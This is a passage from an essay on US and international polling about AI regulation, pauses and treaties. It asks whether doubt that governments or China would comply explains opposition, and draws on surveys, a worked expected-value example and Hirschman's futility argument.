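| Expected development | Hardly at all | A lot | Somewhat |
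| Expected catastrophe | A lot | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Doubt that any government or treaty could control AI | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Doubt that rival countries would comply | Hardly at all | A lot | A lot, but less if inspectors can catch cheating |

Someone who expects a catastrophe whatever happens has little reason to support safety tests, but may still want the extra years that a pause could bring. Feeling personally powerless isn't in the table because it should make people less likely to campaign for a measure, but not less likely to endorse it.

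In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 percent supported heavy regulation and 64 percent supported a pause. The gap is in the predicted direction, but people who have never thought about whether AI is inevitable may also prefer the milder measure.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* offers a better test, since the same people answered questions about slowing AI down and about bans. Once the researchers accounted for worry and trust in companies, doubt about governments went with a slightly smaller drop in support for bans than for a slowdown. This is surprising because two of the three bans were global, which should have made people who doubted governments especially reluctant to support them. Perhaps people who endorse a global ban in a survey don't consider who would enforce it. The survey also asked about "governments" in general, and people may trust their own government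 more than a rival's.

### Confidence in the government

Fox News (2026) found in January that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36 percent had at least some. Pew similarly found that 67 percent of all adults had little or no confidence. The confident share in the Fox poll was down from 39 percent in 2023. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this as growing doubt, but a three-point fall could easily be chance.

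Low confidence in the government hasn't stopped voters from wanting it to act on AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that in Fox's May poll 77 percent called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Fox had asked different voters about confidence in January. If confidence had not changed by May, at least 40 percent of voters, or nearly two thirds of those who lacked confidence in the government, still thought regulation urgent.

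In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and about 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune. The same people answered both questions, so at least 47 percent of adults must have given both answers. But people can disapprove of a president's record without believing that no government could do better.

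Much of the doubt in the Fox poll also seems to be about who is in office. A majority trusted the government to regulate AI in only a few groups, including supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57 percent) and Republican men (55 percent). People who thought no government could control AI would have no reason to become more confident when their own party won.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked instead whether Washington's policies "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways." Two thirds of the 2,064 respondents said they certainly or probably would not. This question measures doubt about what the government will do rather than what it can do. In the 2013 climate survey, doubts of that kind were associated with slightly more support for policy.

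The next table sets the CBS answers beside those from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey.

| | Policy won't ensure appropriate use (CBS News, May) | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 80% |
| Independents | 76% | 61% |
| Republicans | 47% | 58% |

Democrats have the least faith in the government's AI policy and are the most likely to want more regulation. They may doubt the policy because Republicans are making it, and want regulation for unrelated reasons. Independents are almost as doubtful as Democrats but about as likely as Republicans to want more regulation. But that comparison is shaky because Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents and counted people who lean toward a party with that party.

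Worry also complicates the comparison. CBS News' *Most Americans Doubt U.S. Government Will Ensure AI Is Used Appropriately* (2026) reports that people with these doubts were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs. If they want more rules, it may be because they are more worried.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation." People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about AI. Trust in government was not significantly related to agreement, although in the 2023 American survey it was linked to more support for a slowdown.

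The two results are compatible if doubt about governments affects support for restrictive measures but not for regulation in general. A person who thinks officials are clumsy may still want them to require safety tests, but be reluctant to let them halt an industry. The results could also differ because support for regulation was so high in most countries that trust had little room to raise it, or because the two surveys measured trust in government differently.

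### Slowing down when China might not

A voter may think Congress could halt every AI company in the United States but still reject a pause because companies in China would keep developing AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, measured how much this concern matters by asking the same people about AI policy before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

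After respondents heard about China, support for limiting rapid AI development in the US fell from 66 to 50 percent, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. Limits lost about a quarter of their support but remained the more popular option. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted.

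The drop could have a cause other than fatalism. In the same poll, 43 percent agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Someone who thinks that may oppose limits because she expects them to be harmful rather than futile.

More recent pollsters have usually built the rivalry into the question, so the same people didn't answer with and without it.

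| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety and data-protection rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly," or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China," or not | A majority for stricter rules |

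The Fox result comes from *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and the Change Research result from *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Swartz adds that even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned China. A year earlier, most voters in another Change Research survey said they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. Voters would like both the lead and regulation, but most choose regulation if they have to give one up.

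Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 85 percent of Gallup's respondents thought a global contest for the most advanced AI was already underway. Since 80 percent wanted to keep the rules, at least 65 percent held both views, or about three quarters of those who saw a contest. This fits the table of predictions, because a safety rule can protect Americans from American AI whatever China does.

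Mentioning China also doesn't shift support unusually much compared with other changes of wording. *The AI Safety Majority*, a study by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found between 59 and 78 percent support among voters for federal oversight of advanced AI across eight wordings of the question. That 19-point spread is larger than the 16-point drop in support for limits after the questions about China.

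In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were more likely to say so (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent). Thirty-six percent of Americans thought China was already more advanced, 12 percent thought the US was, and a third weren't sure. A voter who believes China is ahead sees less of a lead to lose in a slowdown, but she may also be surer that an American pause wouldn't prevent superhuman AI.

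All three recent questions are about rules or carefulness, and doubt about China should affect support for those measures least. A better test would be to ask people whether American companies should stop developing advanced AI while Chinese companies continue.

### International agreements

Americans are divided on international cooperation over AI, although an agreement with other countries is the obvious answer to the worry about China. In Fox's May poll, 51 percent wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone, and independents split evenly.

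Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, some national and some international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred the international ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred the national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. Doubt that rival countries would comply could produce the same pattern, since people in the two leading AI countries have the most to lose if a rival cheats, but the researchers didn't ask about it. Across all seven countries, the preference for international regulation was only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety over innovation.

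Gallup found more enthusiasm for working with other countries. Forty-two percent of Americans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few close allies, and 14 percent alone. Such a coalition wouldn't include China, however, so the question doesn't cover the hardest part of a treaty, which is relying on China to keep to it. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI.

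Fear of China doesn't necessarily turn people against international bodies. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

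The same people rated their concern about China leading in AI on a ten-point scale, and 38 percent gave it a 10. Each extra point of concern was linked to about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above," but was not reliably linked to the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. So concern about China did not clearly turn people away from international bodies. But a "multinational partnership" could be a group of democracies that runs its own AI, which is quite different from a treaty that China has to obey.

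### People who will stop only if others do

Many people will make a sacrifice for a common good only if others make it too, which economists call *conditional cooperation*. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr demonstrated it in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), an experiment with 44 students. Each student belonged to a group of four and received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

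The students had to decide how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. Half gave more when the others gave more, though usually a bit less than the others' average. Nearly a third gave nothing, however much the others gave.

Futility can't explain why these students held back, since each token they gave helped the other members just as much whether or not those members gave anything. Presumably many thought it unfair to pay for people who contributed nothing. A voter could likewise oppose a national pause because she thinks it would achieve nothing, or because she resents China benefiting from American restraint. A treaty would address both objections if she believed China would keep to it.

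Suppose Carla puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20 percent if American and Chinese companies both carry on. She thinks a pause in the US alone would lower it to 19 percent, because Chinese companies would build the same systems a little later. A pause in both countries would lower it to 5 percent. Either kind of pause would also delay medicines she hopes for, and she would accept the delay only for a reduction of more than 4 points. (This is the reasoning about costs and benefits that led Ben to reject the $200 tax.)

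If *p* is the chance that China complies, the expected reduction in percentage points is

15*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 14*p*

Carla therefore supports a treaty if she thinks the chance of China complying is above 3 ÷ 14, or about 21 percent.

| Measure | Chance that China stops | Expected reduction | Carla's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pause | 0% | 1 point | Against |
| Treaty without inspections | 10% | 2.4 points | Against |
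| Treaty with inspections | 60% | 9.4 points | For |

A pollster who asked Carla only about a national pause would conclude that she is a fatalist, even though she supports a stricter measure, a treaty that would stop companies in two countries instead of one. Inspections could also make the treaty less risky. If inspectors discovered cheating within months, American companies could resume work, and Carla would have waited months for her medicines instead of years.

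Inspections won't persuade everyone who rejects a pause. Someone who believes any government could hide a data center from inspectors will keep *p* close to zero whatever the treaty's terms. In the table of predictions, this person belongs in the row above Carla's, which is the last.

Research on climate policy is mixed on whether public support depends on what other countries do. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little public enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluters with economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty. But in Rhodes and Kulin's survey of arguments for delay, the belief that other countries should act first had the strongest link to opposition to climate policy. Pollsters could test which pattern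 holds for AI by asking a third of their sample about a national pause, a third about a treaty and a third about a treaty with inspections.

### The futility argument

Politicians and businesspeople can argue against a measure by appealing to the belief that nothing will work. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform and named one of them the *futility* argument, the claim that a reform will change nothing because deeper forces decide the outcome. For example, as European countries gave more people the vote, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would go on ruling.

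Competition is usually the underlying issue in debates about an AI pause. In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He also wondered whether every country would agree to stop.

Someone who argues that a pause won't work unless every country joins doesn't have to persuade the public that AI is safe. This is convenient when most voters are worried about AI, since a politician can share their worry and still vote against a pause. The argument applies much less easily to a rule on testing, which doesn't need every country to join.

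President Trump opposes a slowdown for a related reason, that China would gain an advantage. Hirschman called this kind of objection the *jeopardy* argument, because it holds that a reform would endanger something people already have, in this case America's lead. Evidence that China would also stop answers both this argument and the previous one, but evidence that an American pause alone would reduce the danger answers only the previous one, because a voter could accept it and still think the lead matters more.

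*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes fear of falling behind as a powerful argument against AI regulation in Washington, and quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." It says Party leaders in Beijing similarly treat AI as a struggle for national survival and remove restraints that might slow it down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Both accounts of China can be true, because a government may hurry to put AI into factories and offices without trying to build superintelligence. If so,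 a treaty banning only superintelligence would require China to give up less than American opponents of a pause assume.

Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, doesn't dispute that China is racing. But she said she couldn't see why Americans should have to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it," when they could be "more humane about it." Her objection is moral, so even proof that China would never stop might not change her mind.
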